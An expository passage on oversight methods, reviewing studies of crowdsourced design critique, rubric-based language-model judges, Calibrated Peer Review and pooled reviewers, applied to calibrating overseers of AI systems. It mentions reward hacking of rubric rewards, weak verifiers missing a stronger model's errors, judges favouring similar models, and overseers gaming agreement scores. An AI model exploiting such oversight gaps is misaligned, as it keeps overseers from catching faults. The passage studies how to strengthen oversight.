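Luther, Tolentino and colleagues (2015), in *Structuring, Aggregating, and Evaluating Crowdsourced Design Critique*, tried to give this kind of direction to paid online workers, most of whom knew little about design, so that they could criticise posters. In a first pilot, workers were just asked for comments, and only 5 of 65 responses met Sadler's (1989) standard for good feedback. Giving workers separate boxes for the problem and the reason did not help much, but a checklist of possible problems looked more promising.

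Two of the researchers, who had design experience, then went through design textbooks and identified seven principles, such as readability, balance and simplicity. They wrote 70 short statements under these principles, some positive and some negative. A worker who chose "Too much text" saw an explanation of why this was a problem and a general suggestion for fixing it. The worker could then mark the place on the poster and add a comment. With the resulting system, CrowdCrit, novices had to recognise which statement applied rather than compose a critique themselves.

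In the first study, 14 workers and three professional designers each criticised three posters. The average worker chose only 6–8% of the statements that the experts had chosen. Pooling the workers' choices raised the match to 60%, 55% and 45% on the three posters, but statements picked at random matched 57%, 52% and 30%. The 56 random picks per poster, from a list of 70, should cover about 55% of any set of statements, so the 30% was probably low by chance. The workers' choices agreed with the experts' more often than random ones did, so they raised fewer false alarms. But the high overall match came more from the size of the pool than from the workers' skill. The experts also agreed poorly with one another, so their choices are a weak standard for judging the workers.

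The second study followed 14 designers through a poster contest for a music festival. They received about 69 critiques each, found most of them helpful, and used them to change their posters. The study had no comparison group.

In the third study, nine of 18 designers in an online contest received CrowdCrit's critiques. The other nine received a null critique, a message saying only that they were on the right track and should keep it up. The designers with real critiques reported noticing more problems and felt that the feedback had led to a better design. Raters who did not know which kind of critique each designer had received saw no such benefit. Overall quality rose by 0.69 points with real critiques and by 1.00 with null critiques, a difference that was not statistically significant. Simplicity improved significantly more with null critiques.

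With nine designers in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Luther and colleagues suggest that designers worked through the list of critiques fixing small things, and ended up with busier posters. They defend the approach by quoting earlier usability research: "even finding some problems is of course better than finding no problems". But the designer still has to sort the real and important problems from the rest, which is hard with a list of 69 critiques.

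Expert-written lists are also expensive and may not carry over from posters to other kinds of design, so *Critique style guide* (Krause, Garncarz and colleagues, 2017) tried to replace the rubric with advice on how to write a critique. The researchers collected feedback from 176 online contributors on the work of 52 design students, and had instructors, students and other contributors rate its helpfulness. An algorithm then identified language features associated with high ratings, such as specificity and sentiment, and the researchers turned these into a guide with examples. In an experiment with 50 people, those who used the guide wrote feedback that raters judged more helpful.

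A guide like this needs no expert in the subject, but for the same reason novices can't learn from it what to look for. They may only learn to write as if they knew the subject. Perceived helpfulness can't rule this out, and in CrowdCrit's third study the designers' opinion of the feedback was a poor indicator of its effect on the posters.

### Whether criteria help weaker models more

If criteria make up for missing ability, they should help weak judges more than strong ones. Gunjal and colleagues report this pattern. They gave models pairs of medical answers, one approved by a clinician and one that another model had deliberately made worse. Criteria improved the accuracy of judges of every size, with the largest gains for the smaller ones. They then used different judges to train the same model, with these results:

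| Judge | Score of the trained model, with criteria | Without criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen-32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |

The smallest judge gained the most, but there is no trend beyond that. The 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing. GPT-4o-mini, whose trained model scored highest, gained more than either larger Qwen model.

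The criteria explain much of the benefit. Capable models wrote them with a reference answer in view. For example, one question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, and an essential item requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. A judge can check this without medical expertise because the item already contains the answer. When the rubric writers had no reference answers, the trained model's score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%. Nobody can write such an item for a question whose answer is still unknown, and scalable oversight matters most for those questions.

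Criteria also pass on their writer's mistakes. One published example is a chemistry question about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and its rubric gives credit for explaining what immulcifiers do. The items that describe pitfalls are also inconsistent, since one is true of an answer that makes the mistake and another is true of an answer that avoids it. A literal-minded judge would get one of them backwards, so "yes" should mean the same thing throughout a rubric.

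Criteria are also not enough when the overseer falls below a certain level of ability. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual criteria rose from 0.37 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.89 for one with 8 billion. Training on the task raised the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.90. The small models' difficulty was partly in stating their verdicts, since the researchers could read better judgements from the models' internal activity than from their answers.

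Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found that bad criteria can be worse than none. Two judge models, both with 8 billion parameters, had to choose the better of two answers in cases where the worse answer had the more attractive style. A base model wrote several rubrics for each case, and GPT-5 rated their quality. On 300 cases that had both a good rubric and a poor one, the judges' accuracy was:

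| Judge | No rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 50.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 | 61.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so Tulu 3 did worse than chance when given a poor rubric. The comparison is somewhat circular, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one. But it shows that the judges followed the criteria, including the vague and misdirected ones. A randomly chosen rubric made little difference on average.

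Here the stronger judge gained more from good criteria, the opposite of the pattern Gunjal and colleagues found. The order reversed when a larger, 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics. Across four benchmarks, Tulu 3's average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 70.4%, while Qwen3's rose only from 74.7% to 78.4%. Qwen3 had less room to improve and less to learn from the larger model. Since the rubric writer could see both answers, some of its rubrics may also have revealed which one it preferred. When the judges used rubrics from their own base models, Tulu 3 got slightly worse and Qwen3 slightly better. Criteria seem to help a weak judge most when they come from a more capable writer.

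Kawabata and Sugawara addressed misleading rubrics by training the judge to identify and ignore them. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, this raised Qwen3's accuracy from 52% to 70%, but Tulu 3's only from 39% to 46%. When nine in ten were good, Tulu 3 did slightly worse with the training than without it, apparently because it rejected useful rubrics. Recognising a bad criterion also takes ability, so it is safer to test a rubric before giving it to a weak overseer. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes one way to do so. The researchers planted known defects in expert-written rubrics and could identify each defect from measurements of the rubric alone.

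### Making "the argument is convincing" checkable

An expert could replace this criterion, for the essay on American banks, with items that the first-year student can check:

| Item | What the student does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The opening paragraph names a cause of the bank failures | Underlines the sentence | The cause is trivial or false |
| Every figure matches its source in year, place and unit | Looks up each figure | The figures are accurate but irrelevant |
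| Each main point has evidence | Marks the evidence | The evidence fits other causes equally well |
| The essay names a rival explanation and cites a historian who holds it | Follows the citation | The rival is a weak one that is easy to defeat |
| The essay gives a fact that counts against the rival | Copies out the fact | The rival can explain the fact |
| The conclusion covers no more places or years than the evidence | Compares the two | The conclusion is too certain |

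Each item produces something the author can verify quickly, such as a mismatched figure or a missing citation. But an essay could pass all six items even if its evidence doesn't support its claim. Suppose an essay argues that banks failed because they were small, and cites accurate figures showing that most of the failed banks were small. The claim may be true, but most American banks at the time were small, so the figures would look much the same if size had made no difference.

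An expert who notices the problem can add an item requiring the essay to compare the failure rates of small and large banks. The student can check that item but could not have known to write it, and it would be useless for an essay about a different cause. The vague criterion at least covered faults that nobody had foreseen, though only an expert could apply it. The list can also penalize an excellent essay, because one that refutes a rival explanation without citing anyone who holds it fails the fourth item.

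Most of the six items also reward the essay for including something, so an author can satisfy them easily by adding a citation or a paragraph. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same imbalance in the rubrics it analyses, which put most of their weight on what a response should contain and little on what it should avoid. Some items should therefore direct the overseer to look for a fault, as the item on mismatched figures does. CrowdCrit also had an "Other" tab for problems that its 70 statements had missed. A similar open question, with no points attached, lets a student report that something about the small banks seems odd without knowing what is wrong.

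## Calibrating overseers against work of known quality

An overseer can apply a good rubric badly, and the ticks alone don't show how carefully the overseer checked. Calibration tests for this by giving overseers work whose quality is already known. Suppose an expert puts three wrong figures into a bank essay and the first-year student approves it. The student's ticks on other essays then deserve less trust, at least for the item on figures. The organiser can also use the result to train the student or to decide how much the student's judgement should count.

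### How Calibrated Peer Review works

Orville Chapman, a chemist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Calibrated Peer Review (CPR), a web program that lets science teachers set essays in large classes without marking them all. Prichard (2005), in *Writing to Learn*, describes its use in two neuroscience courses. An assignment has five steps:

1. The student writes and submits an essay, for example on how the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals carry signals.
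2. The student scores three sample essays by the instructor, one good, one middling and one weak. This means answering about ten questions, such as whether the essay contains major factual errors, and giving an overall rating from 1 to 10. The program compares these answers with the instructor's, and a student who is too far off gets one more try.
3. The program turns the results into a measure of the student's competence as a reviewer.
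4. The student reviews three classmates' essays anonymously, using the same questions and justifying each answer in writing. The program averages the ratings that each essay receives, giving more weight to competent reviewers.
5. The student rates their own essay.

In Prichard's courses, the ratings of students who failed step 2 did not count at all. For the rest, the student guide *Understanding Your Results* gives the formula for an essay's rating, where s is a reviewer's score and w is that reviewer's weight:

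rating = (w₁²s₁ + w₂²s₂ + w₃²s₃) / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

In the guide's example, reviewers with weights of 0.92, 0.75 and 0.65 give an essay 7, 6 and 2. The plain average is 5.0, and the formula gives 5.5. Squaring the weights matters more when reviewers differ more. Suppose three reviewers have weights of 6, 4 and 1 and give scores of 8, 7 and 3:

| | Plain average | Weighted average | Weighted average, weights squared |
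|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewer with weight 6 (score 8) | 33% | 55% | 68% |
| Share of reviewer with weight 4 (score 7) | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| Share of reviewer with weight 1 (score 3) | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| Essay's rating | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

Squaring the weights makes sense if a reviewer with half the unsquared weight typically makes errors twice as large, because an average is most precise when each reviewer is weighted by the inverse of their squared error. But three sample essays may be too few to measure competence that precisely.

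Weighting also treats the weak third reviewer's low score as a mistake, even though that reviewer may have given a 3 because the essay's main figure does not appear in its source. The formula counts that score as 2% of the rating, although the author or a teacher could check the figure in a minute. Weights are suitable for averaging out noise in grades, but someone should look at a specific, checkable fault report whatever the reviewer's weight.

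### Whether calibration makes reviewers better

Prichard reports that students rated classmates' work more accurately than they had rated the samples. The average difference between their ratings and the correct value fell from 1.04 to 0.88 points in the introductory course and from 1.37 to 0.93 in the advanced one. Prichard takes this as a sign that the calibration worked as training.

However, the "correct value" changed between the two stages. For the samples it was the instructor's rating, and for classmates' essays it was the average of the three student reviews, including the student's own. Including the student's own rating pulls the average towards it. If the reviewers' errors are independent and equally large, this shrinks the typical difference by about 18%, which would reduce 1.04 to 0.85 without any learning. The fall in the advanced course is larger than that, but shared generosity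 could also reduce the difference, because students who are all too generous will agree with one another while disagreeing with the instructor.

Prichard also found that the students' combined ratings were within half a point of the instructor's ratings 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the students rated accurately if the instructor had already seen their ratings. Prichard changed 21% of the essay ratings in one course and 32% in the other, so most of the 75% may be ratings that seemed close enough to leave alone.

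*Improvement in Writing and Reviewing Skills with Calibrated Peer Review* (Gunersel and Simpson, 2009) covered far more students, 789 in courses taught by nine instructors. Writing and reviewing scores both rose as students kept using the program, and the gap between strong and weak students narrowed.

Regression to the mean could explain much of the narrowing. Some students do badly on a first assignment because they are weak, and others because they had a bad day. The second group will usually do better next time whatever the teacher does, and lucky students will do worse. If the researcher sorts students by their first score, and the spread of scores stays the same, then:

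expected later gap = r × first gap

Here r is the correlation between students' scores on the two assignments. If r were 0.5 and the first gap were 20 points, the gap would fall to 10 points even if nobody learned anything.

For reviewing, the correlation may be much lower than that. *Self-regulation of peer feedback quality aspects through different dimensions of experience* (Zhang and Schunn, 2023) followed 2,092 biology students who used a different review system. The accuracy of a student's ratings on one assignment correlated at only 0.22 with their accuracy on the next. At that level, a 20-point gap would shrink to about 4 points by itself. A researcher can avoid the problem by sorting students on one assignment and measuring the gap on the next two.

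Regression to the mean does not explain why the overall average rose. Practice could explain it, but so could easier later assignments or familiarity with how the program awards points. The writing scores are also hard to interpret when students assign them, because a class that becomes more generous will appear to write better. *An Analysis of Calibrated Peer Review (CPR) in a Science Lecture Classroom* (2008) supports this concern. In an introductory zoology class, the program's scores were significantly higher than the instructor's on two of three essays, and the students' writing did not improve over the semester.

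Zhang and Schunn tested more directly whether practice improves reviewing. They counted the comments of more than 50 words that each student wrote on one assignment and measured how the student's reviewing changed on the next. Students who wrote more long comments went on to write more helpful ones, with a gain of 0.29 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra practice. Their ratings did not become more accurate. The estimated effect was −0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.02, so any average benefit must have been tiny.

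Practice may still improve judgment. Everyone in the course reviewed at least four papers per assignment, so the study compares students who wrote a lot with students who wrote less, and the effects varied a good deal between assignments. Accuracy here also means agreement with other students, so a student who learned to see faults that classmates missed would have become less accurate by this measure. The students who received the reviews judged their helpfulness, and they may have just liked longer comments. Still, the study gives little support to the hope that more reviewing will make overseers better judges without an expert's answers to learn from.

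Zhang and Schunn's data also suggest that three samples are too few to measure a reviewer's accuracy reliably. They estimated the reliability of rating accuracy over four reviews at 0.48, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect consistency. Using the standard formula for how reliability changes with the number of observations, three reviews would give about 0.41, and reaching 0.8 would take about 17. Their students reviewed different papers, which adds noise that a common set of samples would avoid, so CPR's weights may be somewhat more reliable. But it would still be unwise to give one reviewer several times another's weight after three essays.

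### What calibrated reviewers still miss

A bioengineering course at Rice University shows which judgements remain hard after calibration. Volz and Saterbak (2009), in *Students' Strengths and Weaknesses in Evaluating Technical Arguments*, had 35 students make posters about experiments on human skin cells. In earlier years, students had reviewed posters in class with a detailed checklist and mostly commented on details such as capitalisation. These 35 students instead used Calibrated Peer Review (CPR). They scored three sample posters, then judged three classmates' posters and their own against 15 statements. The instructor judged every poster on the same statements.

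| Statement | Result for students' reviews of classmates |
|---|---|
| Numbers have the correct significant figures | 71% agreed with the instructor |
| Formatting is consistent | 70% agreed |
| The methods state the experimental variables | 68% agreed |
| The objective summarises the scope of the work | 49% were too generous |
| Key results are interpreted in words | 62% were too generous |
| The data support the results and conclusions | 69% were too generous |

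Volz and Saterbak conclude that trained students can apply criteria that require knowledge or simple comprehension, but struggle with those that require analysis and evaluation. The question format may exaggerate this difference. The four statements with the highest agreement were all yes/no items, on which random guesses would agree half the time, while the four that students most overrated had three possible answers. But guessing would also produce many answers that were too harsh, and fewer than 22% of the answers to any statement were. The students were lenient with their classmates, most of all on whether the data supported the conclusions, which matters most in a scientific poster.

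The calibration was undemanding, since students passed if they matched the instructor on half of the statements. Someone ticking the first 14 at random would match about 39% of them. Volz and Saterbak set a low threshold because they were unsure of their new sample posters, and they planned to raise it. The course is therefore better evidence of the limits of light calibration than of what a strict version could achieve.

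The overall ratings look better. The average of three students' ratings correlated at 0.60 with the instructor's, so students could roughly tell better posters from worse ones. But the students' ratings averaged 6.6 out of 10, while the instructor's averaged 5.0. Students who rank posters well may still approve nearly all of them if the pass mark is 6.

An organiser who knows about this generosity can correct for it. With the averages and spreads that Volz and Saterbak report, the best estimate of the instructor's rating is:

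instructor's rating ≈ 5.0 + 0.85 × (students' average − 6.6)

The formula converts a student average of 8 to about 6.2. This corrects for the students' generosity, but the estimate is still uncertain. Guessing 5.0 for every poster gives a typical error of 1.7 points, and using the formula gives one of about 1.4, so a correlation of 0.60 reduces the typical error by only a fifth.

When students rated their own posters, the correlation with the instructor's ratings fell to 0.17, and the average rating rose to 7.1. Part of the drop in correlation occurs because a self-rating comes from one person, while the peer rating averages three. With 35 students, the true correlation could also be much higher or lower. Even so, having just judged six other posters with the same statements didn't seem to help students rate their own as the instructor did.

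Calibration also doesn't make reviewers equally consistent on all kinds of work. Russell, Van Horne and colleagues (2017), in *Variability in students' evaluating processes in peer assessment with calibrated peer review*, studied 132 students in an introductory environmental science course. Students generally agreed with the expert, but their ratings varied more on middling and weak texts, regardless of reviewing ability. This is understandable, since a good text meets nearly every criterion, while reviewers of a middling one must decide how much each shortcoming matters. Russell and colleagues recommend more specific guidance on choosing a rating, and samples from real student essays instead of ones the instructor made up.

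This does not mean that strong authors are easier to supervise, since reviewers will also agree about work that only looks good.

Xiong and Schunn give the most detailed account of which reviews go wrong. They compared 1,138 student reviews of 293 essays with the ratings of trained experts. The students had received some calibration through a class discussion of two sample essays. Xiong and Schunn counted a review as wrong if its rating was more than one point from the experts' average on a seven-point scale. About 69% of reviews were accurate, 15% were too harsh and 16% were too lenient. These figures slightly overstate the students' accuracy, because Xiong and Schunn first corrected for the students' shared tendency to rate generously.

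They then tested what predicted each kind of error:

| One standard deviation more of | Odds of a harsh error | Odds of a lenient error |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the essay's reviewers | × 2.15 | × 1.06 (not significant) |
| Length of the reviewer's comments | × 1.55 | × 0.56 |
| Reviewer's own writing ability | × 0.74 | × 1.05 (not significant) |
| Quality of the essay | × 1.04 (not significant) | × 0.61 |

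Lenient errors matter more for oversight because they let faults through. Giving more weight to able reviewers would reduce harsh errors but not lenient ones. Sending disputed essays to an expert would also mostly catch harsh errors, partly because most ratings were near the top of the scale, so one very low rating creates a larger disagreement than one very high rating.

Short comments are a more useful warning. A high rating with little written support is more likely to be lenient, perhaps because the reviewer didn't look hard enough to find problems. Long comments don't show that a reviewer was careful, since someone who wants to seem careful can write more. Xiong and Schunn found their predictions too inaccurate to justify discounting reviews automatically, and suggested using the predictions to choose which reviews an instructor should check.

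### Scoring overseers without teaching them to hedge

CPR also grades students on how well they review. In Prichard's courses, 60% of the mark for an assignment depended on how closely the student's ratings of classmates agreed with other students' ratings, and only 15% on the essay itself. Students quickly worked out how to score well. When the program accepted any rating within two points of the average, some gave an 8 to essays that deserved a 9 or 10, because an 8 would be accepted for any average from 6 to 10, while a 10 required an average of at least 8.

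The same incentive punishes a reviewer who finds a serious fault that the others miss. If two reviewers give an essay an 8 and the third notices that its main figure is invented and gives it a 3, the third loses marks for being right. An AI overseer trained to agree with other overseers would likewise be rewarded for predicting their opinions instead of inspecting the work. It is safer to reward overseers only for their answers on samples with an expert answer key, and to hide those samples among the real work so that they have to treat every piece as a possible test.

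### Calibrating the overseers of AI systems

The CPR procedure needs some changes before anyone uses it to supervise a language model. The samples should come from the supervised model or a similar one, and should include plenty of sound work. The organiser should record a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each criterion, because a single competency score would hide the kind of difference found at Rice. An overseer who is reliable on significant figures but very poor at judging conclusions should keep checking significant figures and leave conclusions to someone else.

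Calibrating an overseer takes many samples. Because a strong author makes few mistakes, an overseer may need a false-alarm rate as low as 2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, it would have to review about 150 sound samples without a false alarm. Few people would review that many for each criterion, but a model could do so easily. The samples must be new to the model, since published ones and their answers may have been in its training data.

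A student may learn from seeing the instructor's answers, but to improve a model with fixed weights, the organiser has to put worked examples in its instructions or train it further, and then measure it again on fresh samples. A new version of the model, or a substantial change to its instructions, makes the old measurements unreliable.

### Why success on easy samples may not carry over

Calibration samples are often easier to judge than the real work. In Prichard's published excerpts, the good essay explains clearly and correctly how chemicals travel backwards between brain cells. The weak one is vague and chatty, and gets the science wrong. A student who judged only the prose would rank them correctly and pass.

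Rezaei and Lovorn's two essays would make a much better test. One is polished but doesn't answer the question, and the other is correct but full of writing errors. A full set would also include a polished, correct essay and a clumsy, wrong one. An overseer who relies on polish will then approve one sound essay and one faulty one and reject the other two, which is no better than chance.

Even a well-designed calibration set can overstate an overseer's skill if its samples come from a weaker author than the work to be checked. Suppose an organiser calibrates Zhou and colleagues' verifier on the weak model's solutions, where it caught 68% of the wrong ones, then uses it on 100 solutions by the stronger model, where it caught 17%. If 10 of the 100 are wrong, the organiser will expect the verifier to miss about three, but it will miss about eight. The organiser could not detect this from the calibration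 results, because they accurately measure the verifier's skill on the weak model's solutions.

The organiser can look for this problem by calibrating overseers on work by several authors of increasing ability. If the hit rate is steady from the weakest author to the strongest, the organiser has some reason to trust it for a slightly stronger author. If it falls at each step, the organiser should assume it will keep falling.

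Someone also has to write the answer key, which is difficult when the author is better than the experts. Planting faults partly solves this, because an expert who couldn't find every error in a long proof can still alter one step and know that it is wrong. But experts can only plant faults they can think of, and an alteration may clash with the surrounding text in a way that a strong author's own mistakes would not. The organiser should therefore also have experts spend several days looking for faults in a few of the author's real outputs, and then count how many of the faults they found had also been reported by the overseer.

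## Combining several overseers

Even a well-calibrated overseer makes mistakes, so an organiser may ask several to judge the same work and combine their answers. If four students mark the bank essay, one may be in a bad mood and another may skim the last page. Averaging their marks reduces the effect of such lapses, but not of a mistake that all four make.

### How reliable pooled marks are

*Validity and Reliability of Scaffolded Peer Assessment of Writing* (Cho, Schunn and Wilson, 2006) studied 708 students in 16 courses at four universities. The students used SWoRD, a web program for anonymous peer review. They commented on each paper and then rated its flow, logic and insight on 1-to-7 scales that explained each rating in a sentence. The program graded reviewers partly on how closely their ratings matched those of other reviewers.

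Individual students' ratings were noisy. Single-rater reliability, roughly the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same papers, averaged 0.34 in undergraduate courses and 0.39 in graduate courses. Cho and colleagues cite a lower figure, 0.27, for the professional referees of academic journals.

Averages did much better. Effective reliability is roughly the correlation to expect between one group's average ratings and those of another group of the same size. It was 0.78 in courses with six reviewers per paper and 0.55 in courses with three or four. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two kinds of reliability:

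R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the single-rater reliability, n is the number of raters and R is the effective reliability. The formula treats each mark as the paper's quality plus an independent error. If r is 0.35, quality accounts for 35% of the variance in one reviewer's marks and error for the other 65%. Averaging four marks leaves the variance from quality at 35 but divides the variance from error by four, to 16.25, so quality accounts for 35/51.25, or 68%, of the variance in the average.

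| Raters, each with a reliability of 0.35 | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.81 |
| 17 | 0.90 |

The first few raters help most. Going from one to four adds 0.33, while going from eight to 17 adds only 0.09.

Reliable marks can still be wrong, so Cho and colleagues also compared the students' average ratings with the instructor's in five courses. In two of these, a writing expert also marked the papers, and the students' averages agreed with the instructor about as well as the expert did. Cho and colleagues conclude that the pooled ratings of at least four peers are as valid as an instructor's. However, all five courses used six reviewers per paper, so they provide no direct evidence about four. The comparison with the expert also favours the students, because six students' marks are averaged while the expert's is a single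 mark. A correlation is also unaffected by any generosity that the whole class shares, like that of the Rice students.

Students in these courses still had reason to distrust their marks, because they saw only the marks on their own paper, while the instructor saw averages for the whole class. In an example invented by Cho and colleagues, five reviewers give a paper 4, 5, 7, 2 and 6. The average of 4.8 is close to the instructor's 5, but the student sees reviewers who can't agree whether the paper is excellent or very poor. In three-quarters of the real courses, reviewers' marks on a typical paper varied more than average quality did from paper to paper.

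The students' suspicion was reasonable about individual marks. Averaging makes the panel's mark reliable without making any member more reliable, and an author who revises a paper to suit one reviewer still depends on that reviewer's judgement.

### When overseers share a mistake

In an example from PBS's *Wisdom of the Crowds*, people guess the weight of an ox after a farmer has advised them all to guess low. Their average is too low, and asking more people who had listened to the farmer wouldn't fix it.

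Suppose n overseers make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Then:

share of error variance left after averaging = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging four overseers leaves 25% of a single overseer's error variance if their errors are independent, but 70% if their errors correlate at 0.6. At that correlation, a hundred overseers would still leave just over 60%, so a panel of any size would reduce the variance less than two overseers with independent errors, who would leave 50%.

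The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything the overseers have in common as quality, so this problem doesn't show up in its result. The table compares two panels of four overseers. In both panels, quality accounts for 35% of the variance in each overseer's marks, so the overseers are individually equally good.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two overseers' marks | 0.35 | 0.74 |
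| Effective reliability of the four | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Share of variance in the average that is due to quality | 68% | 43% |

The second panel looks far more reliable but is much less accurate, so an organiser who saw only the marks would choose the wrong panel. Agreement between overseers is good evidence only if their mistakes have different causes, and the organiser can check that only by comparing their marks with an expert's.

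An organiser using language models can easily build the second panel by accident. Running one model six times produces six differently worded critiques, but combining them only removes the random differences between runs. If the fact that most American banks were small is missing from the model's knowledge, it will be missing from all six critiques. Models from different developers may share such gaps too.

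*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar models were by how much their mistakes overlapped. It found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The second finding weakens the case for trying to make a panel safer by filling it with the best models available. But the models studied are now old, and the overlap may differ between tasks, so anyone organising a panel should measure it for their own models and task.

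The planted faults used for calibration make it simple to measure how much a second overseer adds. Suppose two overseers each miss 30 of 100 planted faults. If their errors are independent, they should both miss about nine, and the second overseer would catch about 21 that the first missed. If they both miss 22, their errors correlate at about 0.6, and the second overseer catches only eight that the first missed. A somewhat weaker overseer who misses different faults might be a better addition.

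### Combining critiques

The organiser can average the overseers' scores but not their written comments. For example, one overseer may write that a figure comes from the wrong year, and another that the conclusion is too certain. The organiser can pass on every comment, or only those that several overseers make.

The table applies both rules to four reviewers with the hit and false-alarm rates of the students in Wu and Schunn's *Assessor writing performance on peer feedback*, assuming that their errors are independent:

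| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right, if one case in ten has the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 33% | 11% | 25% |
| Any of the four flags it | 80% | 37% | 19% |
| At least two of the four flag it | 40% | 6% | 42% |

Accepting a flag from any reviewer catches most of the problems but gives a strong author a list that is four-fifths wrong. Requiring two reviewers to agree beats a single reviewer on both rates, although it still misses most of the problems. If the four reviewers always gave the same answers, all three rows would be the same.

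Requiring a majority to reject a solution can backfire when each overseer usually misses the fault. Zhou and colleagues found a 17% hit rate for a verifier checking a stronger model's work. Three independent verifiers with that hit rate would catch 43% of the wrong solutions if any one of them could reject a solution, but only 8% by majority vote. Voting strengthens the tendency most overseers already have, and weak overseers tend to approve a stronger model's work.

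The rule for combining flags should depend on how easily someone can check them. If one student out of four says a date is wrong, someone can look it up, so it doesn't matter that the other three didn't report it. When only one student feels that the argument is thin, it makes more sense to wait for a second opinion, preferably from someone who did well in calibration.

### One expert, one peer or six peers

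None of this shows that several critics lead to a better revision. *You Write Better When You Get Feedback From Multiple Peers* (Cho and Schunn, 2004) reports a small experiment on that question, and *Scaffolded writing and rewriting in the discipline* (Cho and Schunn, 2007) describes it more fully. Twenty-eight students in a research methods course wrote papers on how people learn science outside school. The researchers matched them on a test of basic writing skills and randomly assigned them to receive feedback from an expert, one peer or six peers. The expert had a doctorate in the area and had taught similar courses for eight years. The single peer was the most accurate of each student's six reviewers, judged by agreement with the others. Students did not know who had reviewed their work.

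The same expert then rated every first and final draft without knowing which feedback the author had received.

| Source of feedback | Average change in quality | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Six peers | +0.85 | 0.47 |
| One peer | +0.17 | 0.45 |
| One expert | −0.89 | 0.47 |

Only the difference between six peers and the expert was statistically significant. This is surprising, since the expert was judging the papers and would presumably have liked to see her own advice followed. Cho and Schunn suggest that she may have marked the final drafts more strictly, which could explain why the expert group's papers seemed to get worse, but not why that group came last, since stricter marking would have lowered all three groups' scores. They also suggest that experts' advice depends on knowledge novices don't have.

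For AI oversight, the comparison between six peers and one peer matters more, because a weak overseer's expertise won't confuse a strong author. The difference was 0.68 points in favour of six peers, but the standard errors imply a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 2.0. The experiment is therefore compatible with either a large benefit or a moderate loss from adding five reviewers.

Cho and MacArthur (2010) looked more closely at what students changed in their papers. According to a summary quoted in the blog post *Research* (2011), their study also had 28 college students and the same three kinds of feedback. Students with one expert made more revisions than students with one peer. Students with several peers received the most feedback and made the most complex revisions. Nondirective comments, which let the student decide what to change, led to the most complex revisions, and papers with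 more complex revisions tended to improve more. This fits Wu and Schunn's finding that general suggestions were more likely to help than specific solutions. The matching design and number of students suggest that Cho and MacArthur may have analysed the same experiment, in which case the two papers are not independent evidence.

In both papers, authors with several reviewers got more feedback, and it was more varied. Cho and Schunn note in *Developing writing skills through students giving instructional explanations* that several peers together write much more than one instructor. Any benefit from six peers could come from the extra comments, from readers noticing different things, or from several readers repeating the same point. If the number of comments matters, the organiser can ask one overseer to write more, but if variety matters, the organiser has to find overseers who differ.

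An experiment could separate the first two explanations by giving every author 12 comments. Half of the authors would get all 12 from one reviewer, and the rest would get two from each of six reviewers. Comparing six comments from a single reviewer with 12 would then show the effect of quantity. Both tests would be cheap to run with language models.

### When more reviewers stop helping

Cho and Schunn (2018), in *Finding an optimal balance between agreement and performance*, looked for the best number of reviewers per paper in a study of 248 students in three psychology courses. Each student was supposed to receive six reviews, but some reviewers did not finish and some students reviewed without submitting a paper, so nearly all authors received three to eight.

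The reliability of the marks rose with every extra reviewer, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Cho and Schunn recommend at least four raters to reach the usual standard of 0.60 when a single rater's reliability is 0.26, but the formula gives only 0.58 for four raters, so five are needed. Improvement between drafts, however, rose only up to about six reviewers and then fell. Authors with seven or eight reviewers improved significantly less than authors with five.

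Cho and Schunn's explanation is that too many comments overload an author's working memory. They estimate that an author with eight reviewers received about 13,000 characters (roughly 2,200 words) of comments that the author rated as helpful, while the papers averaged 1,447 words. An author with that much advice might well fix the easy things and give up on the rest.

The exact peak, at six reviewers, is not well supported, because only 23 authors had eight reviewers and 27 had six, the researchers did not assign these numbers at random, and they measured improvement with peer ratings. A language model has no human working memory to overload, so the best number for it could be much higher than six, or lower if it acts on every comment. The extra reviewing time is easier to estimate. The students spent about an hour on each review, so going from four reviewers to eight would have added about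 four hours per draft and raised reliability from 0.58 to 0.74.

Repetition also affects whether authors act on comments. Wu and Schunn (2020), in *When peers agree, do students listen?*, followed 107 secondary school students who each had four reviewers. Experts judged whether each comment would improve the essay, and coders checked whether the student had acted on it. Among 1,582 substantive comments, the odds that a student acted on a comment were 1.68 times as high if the experts had judged that it would improve the essay. Repetition had a stronger effect. Going from one comment on a topic to two multiplied the odds by 2.14, and going from two to three or more did so again, making the odds about 4.6 times as high as for a topic raised only once.

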